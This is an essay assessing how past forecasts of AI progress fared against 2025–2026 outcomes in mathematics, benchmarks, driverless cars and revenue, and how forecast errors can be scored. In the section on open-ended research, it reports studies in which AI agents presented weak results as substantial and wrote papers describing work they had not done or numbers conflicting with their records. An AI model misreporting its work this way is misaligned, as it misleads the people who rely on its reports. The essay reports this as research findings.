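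Forecasters could also have considered the share of problems that at least one model had solved, which Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports was 57% by October 2025. A single model could approach that score just by reliably solving the problems that earlier models had solved occasionally, yet the median member of LEAP's public panel expected a score of only 50% in 2030.

Epoch AI had added a tier of 50 harder problems to FrontierMath and suggested that some might remain unsolved by AI "for decades". In May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported that the system of that name had solved 23 of the 48 problems in the test. Unlike most models tested on FrontierMath, the system had no limit on how much computation it used. About half the problems were thus solved soon after the tier was added, though some of the rest could still take decades.

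### When would AI solve a Millennium problem?

Most forecasts about unsolved mathematics concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Grigori Perelman had solved one by 2003, and the other six were still open when the forecasters answered.

In the December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. The forecast in the 2023 survey was 27 years, or about 2050, so the date moved about four years later while scores on hard mathematics were rising.

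LEAP asked experts how likely it was that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. Their median forecasts were about 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the exact conditions. AI's part counts as substantial assistance if five specialists would agree that it is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". A solution counts only once the Clay Institute accepts it, which requires publication, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

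The superforecaster in that interview, Dan Mayland, gave 2%, 40% and 80% for the three dates. He nearly ruled out 2027 because of the two-year wait. His 2030 figure was about twice the panel's, mainly because Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems.

Online crowds expected an earlier solution than the expert panels did. Around the start of 2025, Metaculus users gave a 58% chance of yes on *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* and a 40% chance on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* If the two answers are independent, they imply a 23% chance that AI will solve one before 2028, more than twice LEAP's figure. In July 2025, traders in a small play-money market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave a 55%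 chance that it would happen by the end of 2029.

Individuals disagreed just as much. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the wave of solved problems. Schmidt made that forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

The mathematician Daniel Litt made a related bet in March 2025 with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI. Litt offered three-to-one odds that AI would not be able by 2030 to write papers by itself that matched the best of 2025, at a similar cost to human experts. Those odds imply he thought AI's chance of doing so was below 25%. In January 2026 he told Epoch AI that AI's mathematical abilities could stay uneven for a long time, but soon afterwards he said he expected to lose the bet.

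### The results of 2026

In its January 2026 announcement *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI said that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved. By July it considered AI's independent contributions to research significant. In August an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten major open problems. The computation for finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

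The best-known results came between September and December.

| Date in 2026 | Problem | What it says or asks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Navier–Stokes (Millennium) | whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys the standard equations for fluids can ever break down | solved |
| 26 October | Exponential Time Hypothesis | solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes a time that grows exponentially with its size | false |
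| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis (Millennium) | the number of primes up to any point stays as close as possible to a known smooth estimate | true |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | no short recipe of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a relative of the determinant, for large grids of numbers | true |
| 4 December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly | false |

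OpenAI found the Navier–Stokes solution. The Riemann proof came from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude. Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof takes up more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge published it as millions of lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and that people posted simpler proofs within days. Computer scientists had assumed the hypothesis in many of their theorems, so AI also overturned a common belief about the mathematics itself. The same two companies proved VP ≠ VNP on the same day, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on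 one sphere* (2026) reports that in December an internal OpenAI model constructed counterexamples to the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

The researchers' median forecast of 2054 was about 28 years too late. Hassabis's forecast of a year and a half from early 2025, which meant the middle or second half of 2026, was nearly right about the date, though another company reached the milestone first.

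LEAP's forecasts are harder to score. The Clay Institute can't accept the Navier–Stokes solution before September 2028, so the 2027 question should resolve "no" even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. A forecast of 7% would then have a Brier score of 0.005, which is almost perfect. If the question had been only whether AI would find a proof, the same forecast would score 0.86. The 2030 question could also resolve "no", because the institute took seven years to recognise Perelman's proof.

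Some of LEAP's low probabilities may therefore reflect the institute's rules rather than doubts about AI. The rules don't explain the forecast by Todd, who calls his 7% "woefully off" and says he misjudged the technology. They also don't explain why the researchers' median forecast was decades away.

A Metaculus (2024) question could also take years to resolve. It requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 the median forecast was December 2035, based on only 17 forecasters. The Riemann proof may not count, because Alpöge worked on it with Claude.

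### Counting solved problems

Companies choose which problems to try and announce their successes, so a list of those successes can mislead. A fair count needs a list of problems compiled for another purpose. METR attempted such a count in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), using lists such as David Hilbert's problems, the Millennium problems and 100 open problems collected by the mathematician Ben Green. It concluded that discovery had probably sped up but that the effect was hard to measure.

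*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) measures a problem's prominence by how often mathematical papers mention it. By December, 32 of the 100 most-mentioned problems had been solved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. If no more than 31 were solved in those 34 years, the recent rate is at least 70 times the earlier average.

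Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. djbinder therefore found no support for the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement. But the number of mentions measures how famous a problem is, and companies have good reason to try famous problems first. The rate also can't last long, because the other 68 problems would run out in just over a year.

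*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI tried about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them on 6 October. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions number about 234, or about 6% of the problems tried. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

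Many mathematicians were astonished by the results. Tim Santens, whose response appears in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought one of them, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". The full hypothesis was resolved six weeks later.

### From known answers to new results

A forecaster could be right about FrontierMath in 2025 and still badly wrong about open problems in 2026, because the second forecast depended on how much harder open problems would be for AI. Todd expected a large gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and having "genuinely novel insights". This was sensible, because someone has already solved every FrontierMath problem with existing methods and in a manageable length. An open problem may be false as stated or need a theory that nobody has invented, and good mathematicians have usually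 tried and failed to solve it.

In late 2025, AI began solving problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but people were solving them quickly too. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the keeper of the main list changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and that some turned out to have been solved years earlier. From this early evidence, a forecaster could reasonably have concluded that AI was finding easy problems that experts had neglected. In January 2026, Epoch AI also questioned how significant the problems were and how hard anyone had tried to solve them.

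In August, even people close to the work could not tell that OpenAI would solve the Navier–Stokes problem the next month. Understanding AI cited OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying the company had tried the Millennium problems without success. The publication estimated that OpenAI had solved no more than 1% to 5% of the conjectures it had tried, and noted that AI had solved only 3 of the 50 unsolved problems in Epoch AI's new benchmark.

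The best models get 94% on FrontierMath, while OpenAI fully solved about 6% of the open problems it tried. But a forecast that AI will solve *some* famous problem depends on AI's best results, not its average. A system that solves only 1% of the problems it tries will still solve about 40 out of 4,000. Lean makes that many attempts practical because it can reject a wrong proof without a mathematician reading it.

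Known methods also went further than people had assumed. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considered as far apart as possible. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. This suggests that "novel insight" was too vague to forecast well. If a model can combine thousands of existing techniques and test the combinations quickly, it can solve some problems that seemed to need a wholly new idea. One example isn't enough to tell how many of the other results came about this way.

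### Mathematical work that nobody has scored

FrontierMath measures correct answers and the December count measures settled conjectures, but neither covers everything that mathematicians do. Tests with human graders come a little closer, though their organisers still choose the questions. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* reports that in a test at Harvard, 30 mathematicians graded AI's work on ten research problems, and seven of the ten got a passing grade across four AI systems.

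Choosing questions is a large part of mathematical research. Tao (2026) points out that anyone can invent unlimited open problems, such as finding some extremely distant digit of pi, but that hardly any of them would teach us much. He thinks fruitful problems could become scarce as AI works through the existing supply. Inventing definitions and concepts is also a large part of research, and a commenter in a discussion hosted by Putera calls it very important and says that a count of theorems misses it. The value of a question or a concept often becomes clear only after other people have built on it for years, so a one-year forecast about either would be hard to settle.

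Mathematicians also explain results, check them and train students. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, which protests a 2026 event where contestants used AI on open problems, complains that AI companies announce theorems and leave this work to others. Its signatories are defending their profession, but the tasks they list are real, and none has a standard test.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects people to find many uses for the ideas in the October papers if they come to understand them. No benchmark measures how well an AI can help with that. The closest figures, from Epoch AI, cover AI use rather than quality. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, but only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

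## Which capabilities came early or late, and why

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress in mathematics and overestimated it in self-driving cars. The table lists the main cases, marked "under" where the forecaster expected less progress than occurred and "over" where the forecaster expected more.

| Target | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people ride in driverless cars | Brin, 2012 | by 2017 | 2020 | over, 3 years |
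| Beat the top Go professionals | Coulom, 2014 | about 2024 | 2016 | under, 8 years |
| Read scans better than radiologists | Hinton, 2016 | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | well behind on hard cases in late 2025 | over |
| Fold laundry like a shop worker | AI researchers, 2016 | 2021–22 | disputable | over, 2 years or more |
| Beat the best *Angry Birds* players | AI researchers, 2016 | about 2020 | unmet in 2023 | over |
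| Outrun people over five kilometres | AI researchers, 2016 | about 2028 | 2026, judging by a half marathon | under, 2 years |
| Score about 85 on CASP's proteins | AlQuraishi, 2018 | 2022, if the fast trend held | 2020 | under, 2 years |
| A million robotaxis | Musk, 2019 | 2020 | none | over |
| MATH score, June 2022 | Hypermind crowd, 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% | under |
| Draw Alexander's five scenes | Alexander, 2022 | within months | 2025 | over, 2 years or more |
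| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance | happened | under |
| Solve a Millennium-type problem | AI researchers, 2024 | about 2054 | 2026 | under, 28 years |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 88% | 80.9% | over |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 62% | 82% | under |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% | almost none |
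| Write 90% of code | Amodei, 2025 | by September 2025 | many teams at Anthropic, not the industry | over |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd, 2025 | 32% | 94% by September | under |

Tasks that end in a written, checkable answer tended to come earlier than forecast, while physical tasks and tasks where one mistake can do serious harm tended to come later. This could be partly because different people made the forecasts. Company leaders with cars to sell made many of the driving forecasts, while researchers and paid crowds made most of the mathematics forecasts. But in the 2016 survey, the same panel forecast both kinds of task, and it underestimated progress in language and code and overestimated progress in folding laundry.

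The pattern has several exceptions. A computer can check all the code in SWE-bench Verified, but AI scored lower on it than forecasters expected. AI was also late to master *Angry Birds*, even though it is a computer game that keeps score. Robots got fast at running sooner than expected, although running is a physical task. No program can mark answers right or wrong when a question has no definite answer, but ChatGPT could answer such questions about ten years before the 2022 panel's median date.

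### Chips, papers and money

A Metaculus tournament commissioned by Open Philanthropy in 2019 covered benchmarks and other measures of AI progress. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers, and an analyst checked where each outcome fell in the crowd's forecast distribution. Overall, the outcomes were spread evenly across the percentiles, as they would be for an unbiased forecaster. But the crowd had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Its forecasts of economic measures, such as technology companies' market value, were slightly too high, but the difference could be due to chance.

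These results could mean that AI improves quickly on tests while its wider effects lag behind, but the analyst doubted that the evidence was good enough to conclude this. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, not AI. The number of papers posted in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions also came due before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after.

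The AI Digest survey supports only part of that idea. Respondents forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The organisers had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but Epoch AI found that this explains only a little of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold from the correct starting figure. Tripling that figure would have given $19.2 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the result, the lowest share for any question that Epoch AI checked.

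The same respondents overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They also underestimated how much customers would pay for AI, even though they were unusually bullish about it.

*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reports that social and political predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's scenarios have also done worse than technical ones. In 2021 Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to start writing notes to themselves and then to work as agents. He also expected a big surge of AI propaganda, which turned out smaller than he feared, and an internet divided into ideological camps, which did not happen. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete. Forecasters can extrapolate from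 trends in benchmark scores, but they have no comparable trends for politics.

### Todd's ranking of forecasters

Todd compared groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. For example, superforecasters expected the combined revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* forecast a revenue rate of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

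Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports few differences between the forecasts of superforecasters and experts, though the experts tended to expect more progress where the groups disagreed. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 forecast benchmark results over one year about as accurately as people who expected it later.

Company leaders do worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a scorecard of 11 prominent predictions. By September, five had reached their deadlines and only one, an Olympiad gold by 2025, had come true. The failures were Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Amodei's about code, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and one by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the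 most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average, and counts one that comes true a year late as a failure. Todd suggests a more lenient correction that allows leaders up to three times as long as they predicted, which would make many overconfident forecasts look accurate.

### Growth in spending

Many forecasters did not account for how much more companies would spend on training. In the 2022 XPT, superforecasters and experts both predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100–180 million. The experts had started with much higher figures but lowered them after discussion, as a reader of Planned Obsolescence pointed out. GPT-4 finished training while the tournament was under way, and Altman later said it had cost more than $100 million. In 2023, Cotra argued in Planned Obsolescence that the most expensive run would probably cost more than $1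 billion by 2025.

Someone who expects training budgets to stay nearly flat for eight years will also expect slow progress on tests, so this mistake may help explain the XPT's low forecasts for MATH and MMLU. It may also have contributed to Coulom's error about Go, since AlphaGo ran on far more hardware than earlier programs.

Spending explains little of Minerva's MATH score, since a much smaller version did nearly as well. It also explains little of AlphaFold 2's success, which depended mainly on a new design. Driverless cars came late even though carmakers and technology companies spent billions of dollars on them.

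The Metaculus crowd's overestimates of computing power are consistent with this explanation. The tournament's questions covered the speed of supercomputers and how much computation a dollar buys. Forecasters could easily overestimate both and still underestimate how much AI companies would spend, which the questions didn't cover.

### S-shaped score curves

Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. If a score *p* gains one unit of log-odds a year, it rises at a rate of *p*(1−*p*), which is about 5 percentage points a year at a score of 5%, 25 points at 50%, and 9 points at 90%. Extending a straight line from the bottom of the curve will therefore underestimate progress, and extending one from the steep middle will overestimate it.

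This could explain why the AI Digest respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified and too pessimistic about two other tests.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Expected gain | Actual gain | Expected gain in log-odds | Actual gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 33 points | 26 points | 1.79 | 1.24 |
| Cybench | 35% | 27 points | 47 points | 1.11 | 2.14 |
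| OSWorld | 24.5% | 36 points | 48 points | 1.53 | 2.10 |

Respondents expected scores to rise by roughly 30 points on each test, although the starting scores differed. The lower starting scores had the whole steep part of the curve ahead of them and rose much further. The average expected gain was 1.48 in log-odds, and applying it to every test would have given forecasts of 84%, 70% and 59% and cut the combined error from 40 points to 29.

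That is a modest improvement on only three tests. Respondents who started from o3's higher announced score on SWE-bench Verified may also have made a different mistake. Scores do rise quickly on the steep part of the curve, as some of them argued, but scores on SWE-bench Verified were already starting to level off by then.

Using log-odds would not have made the MATH forecast accurate. The Hypermind crowd expected a gain of 0.67 in log-odds, and the actual gain was 2.61. After Minerva, a forecaster who assumed another gain of 2.61 would have predicted 93% for June 2023, but the actual score was 69.6%. For protein structure, a log-odds projection was slightly less accurate than a straight line. Log-odds help a forecaster convert a steady pace into a score, but she still has to estimate the pace.

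Todd attributes his FrontierMath error partly to misreading such curves and partly to being unsure which trend to believe. The second explanation fits his forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 better, and the first can't be the main reason. The best score rose from 2% in November 2024 to about 25% when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and even a straight line through those two scores reaches about 65% by the end of 2026, twice his forecast. A line that starts instead from o3's announced 24% in December 2024 is almost flat and reaches only about 26%. His forecast lies between the two lines.

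### New methods and extra effort

Several of the advances that forecasters most underpredicted, including those in Go, protein structure and MATH, followed a change of method. From 2024, companies also relied heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and coding. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. That helps explain why Olympiad gold and high FrontierMath scores came before good research judgement.

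But a new method is easy to credit after a surprise, and knowing about one in advance doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Greenblatt thought that much more reinforcement learning might cause a sudden jump in coding ability by August 2025. Companies did scale it up, but he saw no very large jump. He estimated that the time horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run.

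Publishing a benchmark can also speed up progress on it, because it gives companies a target and a score to advertise. The rapid gains on LAMBADA and SuperGLUE fit this explanation, as does the slow progress on *Angry Birds*, which few laboratories had reason to work on. The Open Philanthropy results fit too, since companies compete to raise benchmark scores but not to increase the number of papers in a field.

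SWE-bench Verified is the clearest counterexample. Some respondents predicted high scores because companies were training models to do well on it. Companies were doing so, but the best score still fell short of their forecast. By Epoch AI's count, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, so even a model that could solve every one of those problems would have scored slightly below the median forecast.

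### Caution and incentives

Superforecasters in the XPT gave AI a much lower chance of winning Olympiad gold than the experts did. One possible reason is that superforecasters mostly proved themselves on geopolitical questions, where they may have learned to expect little change because governments rarely fall in a given month and most crises do not become wars.

Caution helped on other questions in the same tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million. Both forecasts were far too high, but the superforecasters were closer.

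Habits from geopolitical forecasting can't explain why AI researchers forecast that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem in 2054. Superforecasters are also not always the most cautious group about AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that they were the most bullish group about AI's forecasting skill, with a median date of 2028 for AI to match them. Even this was probably too late, since AI had probably caught up with them on that benchmark by July 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters, objects that the questions settled so far are mostly short-term and rich in data, and that the benchmark leaves out teamwork.

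The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* records two other guesses about when AI would match top forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, which looks much closer.

Low pay and awkward software probably made some forecasts worse, but Samotsvety's forecasters had neither problem and still greatly underestimated AI performance on MATH. The Metaculus tournament's cash prizes don't seem to have helped much either. On Metaculus's log scale, a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. The tournament's average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, though the AI questions may have been harder.

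Incentives explain the premature forecasts better. Executives at Tesla, Ford and Lyft had reason to impress investors and little to lose by missing a date several years away. But Hinton had no radiology product to sell, so a commercial motive can't explain every premature forecast.

### Doubts about a faster trend

When progress speeds up, a forecaster has to decide whether the new pace will last. AlQuraishi faced this question with protein structure in 2018, as did Todd and Cotra with coding in 2025 and early 2026. All three gave some weight to the earlier, slower trend and predicted too little progress. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected this mistake and his misreading of score curves, and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

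This explains recent underpredictions well, but it works less well for MATH in 2021, when there were too few scores to establish a trend. Doubt about rapid progress was also reasonable at the time. *AI 2027* predicted that progress would accelerate and was too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified in 2025. Executives who assumed early progress on driverless cars would continue made much larger errors.

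### Why high-reliability tasks came late

Driverless cars and household robots need to work nearly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably language models answer 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96–98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related prompts. A drop of about this size is unsurprising, because four independent attempts that each have a 97% chance of success will all succeed only 89% of the time.

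Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Both are problems for a robot that has to interpret what it sees thousands of times a day. Reliability matters less for a running robot, which can fall many times in practice and needs only one good race to set a record.

### Are checkable and open-ended tasks diverging?

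In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. All three worked on the main study they cite, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). That study gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

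Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. They left more than half of their model budget unspent.

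The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. But a repeat of one test with a different model and different software produced nearly all the same failures, and larger studies had similar results. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck 2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, working on unpublished ideas from scientists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that conflicted with its records. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement that the paper's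 technique did.

These studies are good evidence that a gap exists, but they don't show that it is growing. That would require repeating the same tests on successive models. METR did this for evaluations designed by AI, and its ratings rose within a year, so models are improving at open-ended work too. It is hard to say whether they are improving more slowly at it, because the two kinds of task have no common scale. Naam's figures do show the gap between benchmarks and real work widening, but over only a few months.

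Research in political science gives some evidence against a widening gap. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models could design better studies than a leading political scientist had published. They also cite an analysis in which AI's "experimental research taste" had doubled every three months since December 2025 and passed that of human experts. METR's time horizon on mostly checkable tasks has been doubling about every three and a half months. If the two measures were comparable, the gap would be steady or shrinking, but doubling "taste" may not mean the same as doubling task length.

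Some tasks are hard for AI even when a computer can check the result. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents did worse on complex coding for the software that runs its models than on research tasks lasting several hours. Much of that code can be tested automatically, so the size and complexity of a system also seem to affect how hard a task is.

Open-ended work also includes several skills. Hall and Myers' models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. A reviewer can spot many flaws in a study's design within hours, but it may take years to learn whether a question was worth asking. Companies therefore have much less feedback for training a model to choose questions.

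## How far past errors can be scored, and whether to correct for them

Forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on tests more often than they have overestimated it. Adjusting new forecasts towards faster progress to correct for this can make them less accurate. A correction based on two bad misses in 2022 would have made the forecasts for 2025 worse, although it would have improved some of those for 2026. The errors are also hard to measure, because the choice of forecasts and small decisions about grading can change the size of the average error, and even its direction.

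### Which forecasts get into the record

Famous predictions are a poor sample of AI forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions* grades 12 predictions about 2025 that people made between 2023 and 2025. Ten were false or mostly false, and nine of those overestimated AI. One person predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, but the best score was 37.2%. The only fully correct prediction was a sceptical one from Gary Marcus. The compiler warns of a selection effect, because people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive soon. The list also marks as false a prediction that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI model solving a Millennium problem in 2025, though a single miss is weak evidence that 60% was too high.

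Memory is also an unreliable record of past forecasts. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (November 2024), Carlini urged readers to put their forecasts on record. He pointed out that people forget both what they thought impossible a few years ago and what they wrongly expected to be trivial by now. He suspected that many people with confident opinions about AI would have been just as confident five years earlier. People usually remember their forecasts as closer to what happened than they were, so overconfidence in either direction is easier to see in a written forecast.

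A list fixed in advance avoids both problems. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the following twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for those partly right. On predictions up to 2024, it did best on what companies would do (75% with half credit) and worst on geopolitics and investment (38% each). Most of the misses came from expecting something too soon. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model, which happened, but not within the year.

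These predictions carry no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a 48% success rate is good. It would be excellent if the writers had thought each event 20% likely, and poor if they had thought each 80% likely. The writers also grade their own predictions, and advise readers to be suspicious of the partial marks. The 2025 predictions had two hits, five partials and three misses, so their success rate is 45% if a partial counts as half a hit and 20% if it counts as a miss.

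Fixed lists can still favour tasks that AI will soon be able to do. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra chose two tasks in each of five areas, one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one at about 20%. She was looking for tasks that AI could not quite do yet, so the list contains nothing that might take decades. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) adds that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

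By 13 August, Cotra judged that AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks: playing Pokémon and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad, where several AI systems had a perfect score. She thought AI could probably make a cheap visual novel from a short prompt and was close to making a coherent four-minute video, but she couldn't tell whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Among the harder tasks, AI had arguably produced mathematics worth publishing in a top journal, though perhaps not a well-written paper, and it was nowhere near being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

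Her impression was that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but the number of tasks achieved isn't enough to show that. She had given five tasks an 80% chance and five a 20% chance, for an expected total of five by 31 December, or about three by mid-August if they arrive at a steady rate. By mid-August two had clearly been achieved and two arguably had, which fits that expectation well. Her impression rests largely on mathematics, where progress was far ahead of her forecast, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule.

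Milestones that AI has not met cause the opposite problem. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to beat the best *Angry Birds* players by about 2020. AI still had not done so in 2023, so the forecast was at least three years too early, and the error would grow with each further year without a win. Anyone averaging the errors in years therefore has to guess the final error or leave the milestone out, and leaving it out hides some of the worst overpredictions.

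Levermore (2023) avoided this problem by scoring the probability that the 2016 researchers gave to each milestone being met by early 2023, so every milestone could be scored, whether or not AI had met it. The forecasts implied that nine milestones would be met by then, and Levermore counted ten. The Brier score was 0.21, a little better than answering 50% every time.

### Grading decisions that change the result

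Levermore's score shows how much depends on judgement. It was 0.19 at first. According to a note from Rethink Priorities, he changed his mind about two milestones two days after publication, beating people at StarCraft and explaining a game-playing AI's moves, which raised the score to 0.21. By comparison, making every forecast later by a factor of 1.5 would have raised it to 0.26.

Benchmarks give definite scores, but forecast errors can still be hard to measure because both the reported score and the test itself can change. Epoch AI first gave the best OSWorld score for the end of 2025 as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the revision doubled the error. About a tenth of OSWorld's tasks use live data from the web. Its maintainers also changed most of the tasks in July 2025, half a year after the survey closed, so respondents had in effect forecast the score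 on a version of the test that did not exist yet.

A record can be set on the day of a deadline, as Minerva's score on MATH was, but this seems rare. When Open Philanthropy's analyst looked at the biggest misses in the Metaculus tournament, none appeared to come from a last-minute record.

The date of a forecast matters more often. OpenAI announced o3's high FrontierMath score while the AI Digest survey was open. Epoch AI found that the median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. The combined median of 40% was almost exactly right partly because it mixed two groups that erred in opposite directions.

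The same announcement included o3's high score on SWE-bench Verified, so one model changed the outlook on two questions that a scorer would count separately. If *n* questions have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information about a forecaster's bias as *n*/(1 + (*n*−1)*r*) independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, five benchmarks are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Nobody knows the real correlation for AI forecasts, and the errors in 2025 did not all go in the same direction. But ten misses from one good year for language models may carry only as much information as two or three independent misses.

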